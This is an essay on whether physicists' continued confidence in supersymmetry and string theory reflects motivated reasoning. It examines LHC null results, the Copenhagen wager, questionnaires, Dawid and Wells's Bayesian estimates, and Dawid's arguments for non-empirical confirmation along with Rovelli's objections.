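| Top squark, if the lightest partner has no mass | 1.23 TeV | Greco |
| Top squark, if the lightest partner is only 80 to 173 GeV lighter | 0.50–0.54 TeV | CMS Collaboration |
| Charginos (partners of the W and of charged Higgs particles) | 1.12 TeV | CMS Collaboration |
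| Sleptons (partners of electrons and their relatives) | 0.7 TeV | CMS Collaboration |
| Charginos, if dark matter consists purely of higgsinos (partners of Higgs particles) | 0.21 TeV | Sekmen |

Experimenters derive each limit on a superpartner's mass from a simplified model that assumes particular ways for superpartners to form and decay. The Particle Data Group's *Supersymmetric model assumptions* (2026) warns that such limits should be treated "with extreme care" because they may not apply to realistic models. The limit on the top squark's mass drops by more than half when the lightest superpartner is nearly as heavy as the top squark, because the decays then produce less missing momentum.

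CMS physicists also tested about 500,000 versions of a supersymmetric theory with 19 adjustable parameters. The versions that survived tended to have higher masses. But some with charginos lighter than 1 TeV also survived, mostly those in which the chargino is only about 1 GeV heavier than the lightest partner. Sekmen notes that higgsinos of up to about 1 TeV are still well motivated and consistent with what is known about dark matter. So the LHC has tested some versions of supersymmetry severely and others hardly at all.

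### The Copenhagen wager

The 2000 bet was on whether supersymmetry would be discovered within ten years. According to Woit, a critic of supersymmetry who blogs from Columbia University's mathematics department, 16 people signed against it and 7 signed for it. Delays to the collider led them to extend the deadline to June 2016. According to the Niels Bohr International Academy (NBIA, 2016), everyone could change sides when they renewed the bet in 2011, but few did. Quanta Magazine's *Supersymmetry Bet Settled With Cognac* reports that the renewed bet had 20 signatures for supersymmetry and 24 against. The share betting on a discovery rose from 30% to 45%, mostly through new signatories.

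Few people switched sides, which is weak evidence of stubbornness. In June 2011 the collider had been producing data for only about a year, at roughly half the energy it reached later, and people on both sides kept their positions. A bet at even stakes also shows only which outcome a person thinks more likely, and a bottle of cognac is too small a stake to show much more.

The losers settled the bet in August 2016. Nima Arkani-Hamed, who joined the bet in 2011, handed over a bottle but did not give up on the theory. According to Symmetry's *Winners declared in SUSY bet*, this was because the LHC had collected only 1% of its planned data and he had never expected it to find the simplest kind of supersymmetry. He prefers split supersymmetry, in which some partner particles are light and the rest are much heavier.

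Woit reports that Arkani-Hamed had put the chance of an early discovery at only 50/50. Suppose someone who agreed had a credence of 0.80 in supersymmetry, made up of 0.50 for "true and found by 2016" and 0.30 for "true but not found", with the remaining 0.20 for "false". If the deadline passed without a discovery, their credence should fall to 0.30/0.50, or 0.60. They could therefore lose the bet, concede it honestly and still think that supersymmetry was probably true.

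Gross, who had lost a separate bet, said that he would keep believing in the theory. He advised the young people in the audience to look for something different rather than follow their elders, adding, "But I'm too old for that." This sounds more like the difficulty of retraining than motivated reasoning, because a theorist who was shielding a theory from doubt would be unlikely to send students elsewhere. David Shih, who also lost a bet, still expected a discovery at the LHC or another machine.

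Gerard 't Hooft, who had bet against supersymmetry, and Stephen Hawking, who had not signed the bet, took the null result as a verdict against the idea. Hawking declared his side only after he knew the result. Yonit Hochberg, a panelist, informally polled the room and found that most people expected the LHC to discover something new within twenty years, though not necessarily supersymmetry.

Woit complained that nobody asked the losers which foreseeable data would make them abandon the theory, and he concluded that its supporters would never give it up. He also had a public position to defend, since he had argued against supersymmetry in a book he wrote in 2002 and 2003, but his question was a good one. Some supporters had committed themselves in advance. Woit quoted the theorist Michael Dine, who wrote in 2007 that the LHC would "either make a spectacular discovery or rule out supersymmetry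 entirely". A commenter replied that this was never the consensus of experimenters and that he knew of no such promise in the collider's design reports.

### What physicists said in questionnaires

*Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (Mättig and Stöltzner, 2018) reports a survey sent to about 15,000 authors in particle physics in autumn 2011 and again in September 2012, two months after the LHC's experimenters announced the Higgs boson. It received 1,435 replies the first time and 903 the second. One question was which model would have the best chance of explaining new physics if the LHC found any.

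| Model most likely to explain new physics | Theorists, 2011 | Theorists, 2012 | Experimentalists, 2011 | Experimentalists, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersymmetry | 23% | 25% | 24% | 24% |
| More Higgs particles, without supersymmetry | 10% | 15% | 11% | 14% |
| A Higgs particle made of smaller parts | 16% | 10% | 7% | 4% |

Supersymmetry kept its share of the answers despite another year of null results. But the question was conditional on the LHC finding something new, so the answers show only how physicists ranked the models against each other, not how much credence they gave any of them. If physicists had halved their credence in supersymmetry and in all its rivals, the answers would have been the same. The Higgs results had also just given physicists some evidence for supersymmetry. Mättig and Stöltzner point out that it was the only popular extension of the Standard Model to require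 a Higgs boson lighter than about 130 GeV, and the new particle weighed about 125 GeV.

Theorists and experimentalists gave supersymmetry almost the same share. Experimentalists usually have less of their identity invested in any one theory, so if that investment had driven the answers, theorists would probably have favoured supersymmetry more. This is only a rough test, because many of the theorists must have worked on things other than supersymmetry.

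The physicists also distinguished between the models they liked and the models they expected to be right. After the Higgs discovery, far fewer theorists thought that a composite Higgs particle, one made of smaller parts, was the most likely possibility. When Mättig and Stöltzner asked which model they preferred, regardless of what the LHC might find, the share choosing the composite Higgs fell only from 19% to 14%. This is good evidence against the simple view that theorists believe whatever they find attractive.

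In interviews, one theorist answered Woit's question by saying that if the Higgs boson had weighed 140 or 150 GeV, "my SUSY-models would all be dead" and work on them would stop. That is easy to say now that the Higgs is known to weigh 125 GeV, although the models' prediction of a lighter Higgs predated the measurement. Another theorist was no longer sure that naturalness was leading physicists in the right direction.

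### Leaving the field

Later evidence mostly concerns how much effort physicists put into supersymmetry rather than how strongly they believe in it. Adam Falkowski, a theorist in France, told Scientific American that supersymmetry was a "huge industry" until around 2015, when the LHC found no partner particles after its upgrade to higher energy. He called this the turning point for most of the community. ATLAS split its supersymmetry studies among three groups in 2024, and CMS gave its supersymmetry group a more general name in January 2025. Falkowski says too few motivated people remain, while the leaders of the new groups explain the changes partly as better organisation and say that the searches continue. About a third of the analyses in the renamed CMS group still concern supersymmetry.

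Howard Baer, a theorist who still finds some versions of supersymmetry highly plausible, says that few young physicists now apply for money to search for it. But searches continue, and the Particle Data Group's *Highlights of the 2026 Edition of the Review of Particle Physics* (2026) lists 40 new papers on the subject.

These changes show that null results can shrink a research programme, even one with decades of work behind it, but not that individual researchers changed their minds. A field also shrinks when students choose other topics, and Falkowski says that a researcher working only on supersymmetry is no longer popular on the job market. Those who remain were likely the most convinced to begin with, or have the most to lose by leaving.

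### Dawid and Wells's calculation

In an earlier talk, *A Bayesian Perspective on the Search for Low Energy Supersymmetry*, the philosopher of science Richard Dawid and the physicist James Wells acknowledged that most observers think supersymmetry has lost much of its credibility. They listed Wells, who published papers on supersymmetry with very heavy partners in 2003 and 2005, among those who disagree. In a 2024 paper, they used Bayes' rule to work out how much credence a consistent person should have lost.

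They estimated the probability of six observations if only supersymmetry is true, if only grand unification is true, if both are true, and if neither is.

| Observation | Neither | Supersymmetry only | Grand unification only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known matter particles fit the groups that grand unification requires | 0.032 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| The force strengths meet at a high energy | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 1 |
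| The Higgs boson is far lighter than the scale of gravity | 0.000001 | 0.03 | 0.000001 | 0.03 |
| Nobody has seen a proton decay | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The Higgs boson is lighter than 150 GeV | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| LEP and the LHC revealed no partners | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The 0.5 in the last row comes from split supersymmetry. Dawid and Wells count it as a kind of low-energy supersymmetry and give it half of the initial credence. Its heavier partners could weigh up to about 1,000 TeV, so a null result at the LHC would not be surprising. Split supersymmetry does not remove the coincidence in the Higgs mass, so they drop that observation when they calculate credences after the LHC.

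They also describe several imaginary physicists. The optimist and the neutral physicist start supersymmetry at 2.5%, assuming that about one in forty theories that look as promising turns out to work. They raise this to 10% because the theory is elegant, has a place in string theory and offers a candidate for dark matter. They give grand unification 5%. The pessimist halves both figures. For each of the main coincidences, such as the meeting of the force strengths, the neutral physicist gives a 2.5% chance that the true explanation is something nobody has thought of. The optimist gives half that chance and the pessimist twice as much.

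For the neutral physicist, the initial credence that both theories are true is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.005. But the observations, including those from the LHC, are about 550 times as probable if both theories are true as if neither is. Multiplying each starting credence by the probability of the observations gives these weights:

- both true: 0.00114
- grand unification only: 0.00063
- neither: 0.00035
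- supersymmetry only: 0.00003

The collider data lower the probability of supersymmetry from 0.69 to 0.54. The optimist's credence falls from 0.82 to 0.61, the pessimist's from 0.22 to 0.19, and that of a neutral physicist who distrusts naturalness from 0.63 to 0.54. Dawid and Wells conclude that a consistent person should have lowered their credence only moderately.

They also conclude that naturalness was never the strongest argument for supersymmetry. However extreme the coincidence, it counts against the alternatives only to the extent that one is sure no unknown explanation exists. With the neutral physicist's numbers, naturalness raises the odds of supersymmetry against its rivals by a factor of only about 1.7. Theorists who thought that naturalness practically guaranteed a discovery were therefore overconfident, even under a model whose assumptions favor supersymmetry.

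### Changing the inputs

To see which assumptions produce the moderate fall, one can run the model again and change one input at a time.

| Credence in supersymmetry | Optimist | Neutral | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the LHC, as published | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| After the LHC, as published | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| After, if grand unification starts with a fifth of its credence | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
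| After, if split supersymmetry starts with a tenth of the credence in supersymmetry instead of half | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| After, leaving out the Higgs mass | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Before, if physicists already knew that the Higgs was light | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

Grand unification matters a great deal to the estimate, as Dawid and Wells acknowledge. If the neutral physicist gave it no credence, their final credence in supersymmetry would be 0.08. No experiment has confirmed grand unification, and it has survived one failed prediction. In the early 1980s theorists expected experimenters to see protons decay, but in 1983 researchers at a large experiment reported seeing none. Dawid and Wells argue that theorists had understated the uncertainty of their calculations. They do count the failure against the theory, giving it a probability of 0.1 without supersymmetry and 0.5 with it.

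The treatment of split supersymmetry matters even more. If it received a tenth of the initial credence instead of half, the neutral physicist's credence would fall from 0.74 before the LHC to 0.19 after it, which is not a moderate drop. Half is a generous share for a version that gives up naturalness, the main reason for expecting partners at the LHC. Dawid and Wells also count split supersymmetry as low-energy supersymmetry, which is disputable because its heavier partners could weigh about seventy times the LHC's total collision energy. Arkani-Hamed and Savas Dimopoulos began the title of their paper on the idea with *Supersymmetric Unification Without Low Energy Supersymmetry*. Woit discussed the paper when it was new in *Attack on the Main Argument for Supersymmetry*.

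By their numbers, the neutral physicist's probability of 0.69 before the LHC was made up of about 0.48 for ordinary low-energy supersymmetry and 0.21 for the split kind. Afterwards, virtually all of the remaining 0.54 belongs to the split kind. People who say the LHC nearly ruled out supersymmetry and people who say it only moderately weakened the case for it can therefore both be right, because they are talking about different hypotheses. Most physicists who expected a discovery at the LHC had the ordinary kind in mind.

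The Higgs mass is the easiest input to criticise. Dawid and Wells treat a Higgs boson lighter than 150 GeV as news from the LHC, which offsets much of the effect of the null result. But Mättig and Stöltzner note that precise measurements at LEP had already indirectly indicated a Higgs lighter than 157 GeV. If physicists already knew that the Higgs was light, their credences before the LHC should be higher and should fall further. The pessimist's credence would then halve, from 0.39 to 0.19, instead of hardly falling. The right size for the fall is probably between the two, because the indirect measurements assumed the Standard Model and many physicists in 2011 doubted that its Higgs boson existed.

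The model is also one-sided about dark matter. Dawid and Wells raise the starting credence in supersymmetry because it offers a candidate for dark matter, but they do not lower it to account for detectors' failure to find such particles, a failure they had listed in their talk. If the neutral physicist started at 0.06 instead of 0.10, the final credence in supersymmetry would be 0.41.

Hossenfelder has a more basic objection to calculations like this. She argues that the supposed improbability of a number such as the Higgs mass supports no conclusions unless physical laws determine how probable each value is. Her objection would undermine both the argument from naturalness and the estimate that the force strengths would rarely meet by chance. Dawid and Wells answer that it would also protect supersymmetry from the null results, because excluding a range of masses counts against the theory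 only if the partners were likely to lie in that range. They are right that a critic cannot reject such probabilities when judging naturalness and then rely on them to rule out supersymmetry.

A motivated theorist could easily have chosen these inputs, because no experiment fixes the credence in grand unification or the share of split supersymmetry, and Dawid and Wells chose every figure after they knew the results. Their consistency requirement rules out some tricks, such as counting the excluded masses while ignoring the Higgs, but it does not stop a supporter from choosing a favorable figure at each step or a hostile critic from choosing an unfavorable one. Dawid and Wells say they are not advocating particular values, and their model is more useful for finding what people disagree about than for settling the disagreement.

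### Who was entitled to keep believing

Whether a physicist was justified in losing so little credence depends on what they thought before the collider started. Arkani-Hamed had proposed split supersymmetry in 2004, and Wells had published on heavy superpartners even earlier. Both can say they thought a null result quite possible, and a small loss of credence is consistent with their earlier work. According to Woit, though, Arkani-Hamed said he came to the idea after realising that experiments before the LHC had already ruled out the conventional picture. Split supersymmetry was therefore a repair after earlier null results, and its supporters should have lowered their credence in supersymmetry then.

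Someone who agreed with Dine in 2007 has no such defence, because they had given a null result a probability of nearly 0 if supersymmetry was true. They cannot now use 0.5 without admitting that their earlier confidence was a mistake. A theorist who silently replaced one figure with the other would be doing what Kunda describes, finding a respectable argument for the conclusion they want. Showing that this happened would require statements by the same person from before and after the LHC's results. The wager records which side each person took, and the questionnaires are anonymous, so neither provides such statements.

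Physicists can reasonably pursue a theory they doubt, so their continued work on supersymmetry is little evidence of unwarranted certainty. Continued belief in it is somewhat stronger evidence, but a believer may hold a defensible credence of 0.5 or 0.6. Near-certainty is not defensible, since even Dawid and Wells's optimist, whose inputs are all generous to supersymmetry, ends with a credence of 0.61.

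The clearest signs of overconfidence come from the years before the collider. Falkowski recalls that, when he was a student, supersymmetry was "almost a fact" to most researchers working on it. The optimist in Dawid and Wells's model had a credence of only 0.82 at that stage, and that figure rests on assumptions they made with hindsight. Motivated reasoning about null results cannot explain confidence that came before most of them. Self-selection and a shared trust in naturalness explain it better, and both could have misled people with little personal stake in the theory.

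## String theory: the arguments for trusting it without experiments

String theory requires supersymmetry but does not fix the masses of the partner particles, so the LHC's search for them, which found none, tested the theory only weakly. Physicists have studied string theory as a theory of all the forces since 1974 and have found no other practical test. A theorist who is still confident in it may be protecting a life's work or may have good arguments.

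### Strings, and why nobody can see them

In string theory, different particles are different vibrations of tiny strings. Strings with loose ends can account for the known particles, and closed loops can account for gravitons, the hypothetical quanta of gravity. The theory is mathematically consistent only in ten dimensions of space and time. We observe four, so theorists suppose that the other six are curled up too small for us to detect.

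String theory began as a theory of hadrons, the particles that feel the strong force. In 1968 Gabriele Veneziano found a formula for how hadrons scatter off one another, and other physicists realised that it described vibrating strings. Quantum chromodynamics, which explains hadrons through quarks and gluons, replaced string theory as the account of these particles. In 1974 Joël Scherk and John Schwarz proposed that the same mathematics might describe every force, including gravity.

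Wolchover, in *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?*, gives the scale of the strings as about 10^-33 cm. To examine anything that small, physicists would need collisions at about 1.2 × 10^19 GeV, roughly 900 trillion times the energy of the LHC's collisions. A collider with magnets as strong as the LHC's would need a ring about 2,500 light years around to reach that energy.

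String theory predicts a distinctive series of ever heavier particles with ever higher spin. These could turn up at lower energies, but nothing requires them to. Cheung, Remmen and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory, write in *Strings from Almost Nothing* (2025) that experiment will not settle the matter in the foreseeable future, "or perhaps ever".

A second obstacle emerged in the early 2000s, when theorists showed that there are at least 10^500 ways to curl up the extra dimensions. Each would give a universe with different particles and forces. String theorists had hoped to calculate the masses and charges that physicists have to measure to use the Standard Model. Cabrera, in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*, explains that nobody knows which of these solutions describes our universe, or why.

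If each measured digit ruled out nine solutions in ten, physicists would need 500 digits to get down to one, and all the measured constants of particle physics together have far fewer. Some solutions would probably match the known numbers by luck, so finding one that did would be only weak evidence for the theory.

### What impressed the theorists

The first attraction of string theory is that it produces gravity without assuming it. *Selected topics in string field theory* (2025) describes how the vibrations of closed strings include a massless particle with two units of spin, as a graviton should be. Strings can move consistently only through a spacetime that obeys Einstein's equations, at least approximately. Other attempts to combine gravity with quantum theory had led to calculations full of infinities.

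Elementary particles differ from their mirror images, and quantum theories with this feature are prone to inconsistencies called anomalies. Anomalies were a serious worry for string theory until 1984, when Schwarz and Michael Green calculated that all the terms that would cause them cancel. The terms might not have cancelled, and many physicists took up the theory because they did. But passing a consistency test shows only that a theory could be true, and the Standard Model also passes this one.

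The third result concerns black holes. In the early 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking used thermodynamics to work out a black hole's entropy, which measures how many hidden arrangements its interior could have. They could not say what was being arranged. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa built a model black hole out of D-branes, the surfaces on which open strings end, counted the possible arrangements, and got the same formula. Their black hole was idealised, with a great deal of supersymmetry. Nobody has measured the entropy of a real black hole, so the agreement is between two calculations, but it is still impressive because Strominger and Vafa could not adjust the count to fit.

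### Deriving string theory from other principles

Since about 2020 some physicists have worked in the opposite direction. They write down principles that any acceptable theory should satisfy and ask which scattering formulas satisfy them all, a method they call bootstrapping. A scattering formula, or amplitude, gives the probability of each outcome when particles collide. Veneziano's formula is the amplitude for open strings:

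A(s, t) = Γ(−s) Γ(−t) / Γ(−s−t)

Here s is the square of the collision energy, t describes how much momentum the particles exchange, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. The amplitude becomes infinite whenever s matches the squared mass of a particle that the collision could create. Its behaviour near such a point, called the residue, shows which spins that particle can have. For strings, the residue at the nth mass is proportional to

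(t+1)(t+2)…(t+n)

and so is zero at t = −1, −2, and so on down to −n.

Cheung and colleagues first showed that in any amplitude that respects relativity and gives probabilities adding up to 1, the residues at very high masses must vanish at certain values of t. The faster the amplitude falls with energy, the more of these compulsory zeros there are. They then assumed that the amplitude falls faster than any fixed power of the energy when the particles exchange enough momentum ("ultrasoftness"), and that the residues have no zeros except the compulsory ones. Under these assumptions, the squared masses must rise in equal steps with spin, and only two formulas are possible, Veneziano's and its counterpart for closed strings.

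They call the assumption about zeros their least conservative one. They acknowledge that extra zeros "are certainly allowed" and describe the string formula as the simplest consistent amplitude. So they have shown that strings follow if scattering in nature is ultrasoft and the simplest consistent amplitude is the correct one. Earlier, in *Bootstrap Principle for the Spectrum and Scattering of Strings* (2024), Cheung, Hillman and Remmen had also arrived at Veneziano's formula as the only solution. They assumed that the amplitude falls faster than any power of the energy, and that the contributions of high-spin particles cancel at an infinite sequence of values of t. When they weakened the first assumption to require only that the amplitude vanish at high energy, a family of solutions with three adjustable parameters remained.

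Elvang, Herderschee and Morales (2026), in *String Theory from Maximal Supersymmetry*, started further from string theory, with a theory of particles without gravity that has the largest possible amount of supersymmetry. They added every correction that unknown heavy particles could cause. Physicists normally treat the coefficients of these corrections as independent. Elvang and colleagues calculated how six particles scatter and found that supersymmetry relates the coefficients to one another. For example, with the coupling set to 1, the coefficient they call a₂,₀ has to be two-fifths of the square of a₀,₀.

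They then required probabilities to add up to 1 and the amplitude to behave properly at high energy. When they plotted two ratios of coefficients against each other, the remaining values lay on a very thin curve. The number that fixes the curve's shape was 1.232, compared with 1.2321 for strings. This was strong numerical evidence, and in October Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) supplied a proof under explicit assumptions in *Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes*.

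One of those assumptions is that certain six-particle amplitudes look the same in a mirror. Without this condition, the relations that Elvang and colleagues find between the coefficients disappear. The condition also excludes a known alternative, a version of the same supersymmetric theory in which some particles have acquired mass. Huang and colleagues do not know whether the condition follows from a deeper principle.

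For gravity the result is weaker. In *Gravitational Effective Theories with Maximal Supersymmetry and a Peculiar Parity*, Berman, Caron-Huot and colleagues (2026) found two leading candidates, the closed-string amplitude and one in which infinitely many particles of different spins have the same mass. Only the string amplitude remains if the lightest massive level contains a finite number of spins. That is a reasonable extra assumption, because Cheung and colleagues argue that an infinite number at one mass would describe an object of unlimited size. But Berman and colleagues point out that the mirror condition can hold only approximately, since rarer processes involving loops of particles always break it.

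None of these results include loop corrections. Elvang and colleagues expect uniqueness to fail below ten dimensions once these are included, because the answer will then depend on how the extra dimensions are curled up. The theorems therefore do not narrow down the 10^500 solutions.

### What the theorems are worth

If a proof shows that certain assumptions imply string theory, nobody can consistently give string theory a lower probability than the assumptions. Someone who gives string theory 0.3 and the assumptions 0.5 has to raise the first number or lower the second, but someone who gives string theory 0.3 and the assumptions 0.1 has no reason to change either.

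Ultrasoftness was already a known property of strings, and a physicist who doubts string theory may have no other reason to believe in ultrasoftness. Woit called its use here "sophistry". Maximal supersymmetry is a standard assumption with a long history outside string theory, but physicists do not see it in nature at the energies they can reach. Pedro Vieira, who helped start this line of research, told Wolchover that the conclusion probably extends to real particles, but that proving this would be difficult or impossible.

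All of these proofs concern particles scattering in flat spacetime. Astrid Eichhorn, who works on a rival theory called asymptotic safety, makes the more basic objection that at the energies where gravity becomes quantum, spacetime may fluctuate so wildly that such scattering has no meaning. Grant Remmen, who co-wrote *Strings from Almost Nothing*, replied that any complete theory of quantum gravity should still predict what happens in flat space. His point is persuasive, but it does not address Eichhorn's worry that the scattering picture may fail at very high energies even there.

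Some of the evidence about these researchers' motives is reassuring. Several of them told Wolchover that they were agnostic about whether string theory is true. They also publish unwelcome results. Numerical tests had suggested that Veneziano's formula might be the one that minimizes a certain coefficient, which would have been an elegant way to single it out, but *IR extremality and UV softness in string bootstrap* (2026) reports two explicit counterexamples. Sabine Hossenfelder, a critic of string theory, said that one of Cheung's bootstrap papers strengthened the argument for it, only weeks after she had compared the theory to a zombie.

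### Dawid's three arguments

The most careful general defence of trusting an untested theory comes from Dawid. He calls it non-empirical confirmation, which means raising credence in a theory through facts about the research process and not through data that the theory predicts. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, sets out three arguments:

- **No alternatives.** Scientists have looked hard and long for another solution to the same problem and have not found one.
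- **Past success.** Earlier theories in the field that met similar conditions usually turned out well when experimenters tested them.
- **Unexpected explanatory links.** The theory turned out to solve problems that nobody had designed it to solve.

All three arguments work by supporting the hypothesis that very few theories can account for what is known and still differ in what they predict for future experiments. If only one such theory is possible and physicists have it, it is probably right. Dawid means "right" in the limited sense that the theory is viable, meaning its predictions agree with all the data anyone could collect within a given range of experiments.

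Dawid excludes elegance, simplicity and gut feeling, which physicists often use as arguments, because there is no agreed way to measure them and no observation connects them with truth. He also doubts arguments based on the new mathematics that a theory has inspired, since imagining a more complicated world than ours might inspire even more. Excluding simplicity affects the uniqueness results too. Cheung and colleagues reach a single answer by asking for the simplest consistent amplitude, so by Dawid's standard that step does not support the theory.

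String theory's best example for the third argument is gravity, which appeared in a formula meant for hadrons. According to this argument, a theory that solves many problems is a sign that few theories are possible. If a hundred problems have solutions and only ten theories are possible, an average theory must solve about ten problems, but if a thousand theories are possible, most will solve one or none. As Dawid concedes, though, the problems may be connected for reasons that have nothing to do with the theory. Any consistent quantum theory of gravity would have to contain gravitons and avoid anomalies, and it would probably give black holes the right entropy. In that case, string theory's three famous successes are closer to one success. String theory also failed to describe hadrons, which was its original purpose.

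The argument from past success depends on which theories are counted. Dawid's strongest example is the Higgs mechanism, which nearly all particle physicists trusted before experimenters at the LHC found the particle in 2012. A fair count would also include low-energy supersymmetry, which many theorists thought almost certain, and the grand unified theories that predicted proton decay, which experiments in the early 1980s did not find. Van Dongen (2021), in *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics*, adds that general relativity is an awkward example because rival theories existed while Einstein was developing it.

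### How hard has anyone looked?

The no-alternatives argument has a weakness, which Dawid acknowledges. Physicists may have found no rival to string theory because none exists, or because they were not diligent or clever enough to find one.

Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that string theory has no rivals. If it has none, give it a 0.9 chance of being right, which leaves a little room for the possibility that physicists have misunderstood the problem itself. If rivals exist, give it a 0.1 chance, because one of them may be the right theory. Before anyone looks, the credence in string theory should be

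0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Now physicists look for rivals and find none. If there are none, this was bound to happen. If there are some, it happens with probability m, the chance of missing them. By Bayes' rule, the chance that there are no rivals becomes

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8m)

If physicists would miss existing rivals half the time, the probability that no rivals exist, given that none has been found, is 0.33, and the credence in string theory rises to 0.37. If they would miss them 95% of the time because few people are looking, that probability is 0.21 and the credence reaches only 0.27. Physicists can truthfully report in both cases that nobody has found an alternative, but in the second case the report provides almost no evidence for string theory.

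The chance of missing a rival depends on how many groups look for one. Suppose each group has a 5% chance of finding a rival if it exists, and that the groups work independently. The credence is 0.27 if one group searches and fails, 0.37 if 14 do, and 0.78 if 60 do. The more attached a field's members are to a single theory, the fewer groups will look for others, and the less their failure to find any supports the theory.

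The starting assumption matters as well. The table gives the credence in string theory for three different chances that it has no rivals.

| Chance of no rivals | Credence before anyone looks | None found, 95% chance of missing them | None found, 50% chance | None found, 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

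Dawid calls confirmation significant if it leads to a substantial probability from a wide range of starting probabilities. The no-alternatives argument meets this standard after a thorough search, when even the most sceptical person in the table ends with a probability of 0.51. It doesn't after a half-hearted search, because people's probabilities change little.

Dawid thinks the argument from past success can make up for this. He reasons that if earlier theories without known rivals usually succeeded, the scientists who found no alternatives to them were probably not just unimaginative. In the table, a good record would justify starting in the bottom row. But if few people are looking for rivals to string theory, the search then adds only 0.01, and almost all of the credence comes from the record. Dawid also worries that string theory is so much harder than its predecessors that physicists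 may be worse at judging what alternatives are possible, so he thinks it needs all three arguments together. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) also requires at least two of them for inflation.

Nobody has measured how thoroughly physicists have searched for rivals to string theory. They have looked, and have developed several other approaches to quantum gravity, including loop quantum gravity and asymptotic safety. But string theorists form one of the largest communities in theoretical physics, and for many years they produced most of its most-cited papers. Wolchover writes that no other theory worked well enough to allow calculations as explicit as the black hole count, but that may be partly because fewer people worked on the rivals.

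Motivated reasoning could enter here even if no one ignores a fact. Starting from the middle row, a string theorist who believes that physicists would miss a rival only 5% of the time will have a credence of 0.77. If the true figure is 95%, the credence should be 0.27. People who have spent their careers on the theory are best placed to judge how thoroughly physicists have searched for rivals, but they also have the most to gain from concluding that the search was thorough.

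The uniqueness theorems are valuable for the same reason. Within the class of theories that a theorem covers, physicists cannot have overlooked a rival. *Formal Theory at ICHEP 2024* (2024) reports a proof that, in eight and nine dimensions, every consistent theory of a certain highly supersymmetric type comes from string theory. Suppose such results persuade someone to double their estimate of the chance that string theory has no rivals, from 0.2 to 0.4. Their credence in string theory would then be 0.43, even if hardly anyone had searched for rivals in the ordinary way. Doubling may be too generous, since the classes covered so far do not include a world like ours.

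### Rovelli's objections

Carlo Rovelli, a physicist who helped create loop quantum gravity, criticized Dawid's approach in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016). He agrees that scientists have always used non-empirical arguments to choose what to work on. Kepler trusted Copernicus's theory before it made better predictions than the old astronomy, and Einstein trusted general relativity before anyone saw the Sun bend starlight. But Rovelli objects that Dawid blurs the line between a promising theory and a reliable one.

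Part of the trouble is that Bayesian philosophers say evidence "confirms" a claim if it raises the claim's probability even slightly, while physicists and the public take a confirmed theory to be one they can rely on. According to Rovelli, some string theorists were too pleased to hear that their theory had plenty of confirmation. David Gross, who kept believing in supersymmetry, endorsed Dawid's book in a lecture at the main string theory conference in 2014.

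Dawid replies that he never meant conclusive confirmation. He writes that no field of science has ever achieved it without experiments, and that he does not expect physics to. Readers who dislike the word "confirmation" may substitute "assessment". This settles the dispute over terminology. The two men agree that string theory is not established, but they still disagree about how much the arguments should raise its probability.

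Rovelli's second objection is to the no-alternatives argument itself. A theory lacks alternatives only under a set of assumptions, and any theory is the only option under some set. Loop quantum gravity is also "the only game in town" to those who accept its assumptions. In the worked example, someone has to decide whether loop quantum gravity counts as a rival. If it does, the credence in string theory falls to 0.1. Someone who is evenly divided on the question and thinks physicists would miss other rivals half the time ends at 0.23, slightly below the starting point of 0.26. Supporters of string theory usually answer that loop quantum gravity is not a satisfactory solution, and they may be right, but they are judging a competitor to their own theory.

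Daniele Oriti, who works on a different approach to quantum gravity, finds Dawid's use of the arguments for string theory "extremely generous and not really solid". In *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), he notes that cautious scientists usually defend the weaker claim that a theory is the best available. The best available theory can still have a low probability, as all three theories of the Moon's origin did before 1975.

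Rovelli also lists string theory's failures. Thirty years earlier, its supporters had expected to calculate all the parameters of the Standard Model and to explain why there are three families of particles. They later predicted a negative cosmological constant (the measured one is positive), changes to Newton's law of gravity at distances below a millimetre, black holes at the LHC and low-energy supersymmetry. Rovelli argues that each failure should lower credence in the theory, because a success would have raised it, and that the missing supersymmetric particles should lower it "dramatically".

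He is right that finding no partner particles should lower confidence in string theory, but he has not shown that the drop should be large. Suppose the chance of the LHC finding none was 0.7 if string theory is true and 0.9 if it is false. Someone who began with a credence of 0.50 in string theory should then lower it to 0.44. The drop would be large only if string theory had made the discovery nearly certain, which it did not, because it did not fix the particles' masses. With the same figures, finding the particles would have raised that credence to 0.75.

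Rovelli ends by arguing, as many critics of physicists do, that scientists who have devoted their lives to a theory find it hard to let go and use non-empirical arguments to save their beliefs. He gives no evidence about anyone's motives, and he has devoted much of his own life to a competing theory. His better argument, which doesn't depend on motives, is that science became reliable by checking beliefs against nature, because everyone tends to be blinded by their own. He compares this to medicine, which made most of its progress once doctors tested their remedies statistically instead of trusting plausible reasoning.

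### Einstein as a precedent

Supporters and critics of string theory both cite Einstein. Supporters see him as the model of a theorist who reached the truth by thought. But van Dongen points out that Einstein was checking general relativity against Mercury's orbit while he was still building it. Einstein also had competitors, and the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which Le Verrier had blamed on a hypothetical planet called Vulcan, gave him a measured number to aim at, which string theorists don't have.

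Einstein spent the last thirty years of his life looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism, guided mostly by mathematics, and did not find one. His earlier success came when he had an observation to guide him. This is only one career, and the later problem may have been harder, but his record is a poor precedent for trusting theory alone.

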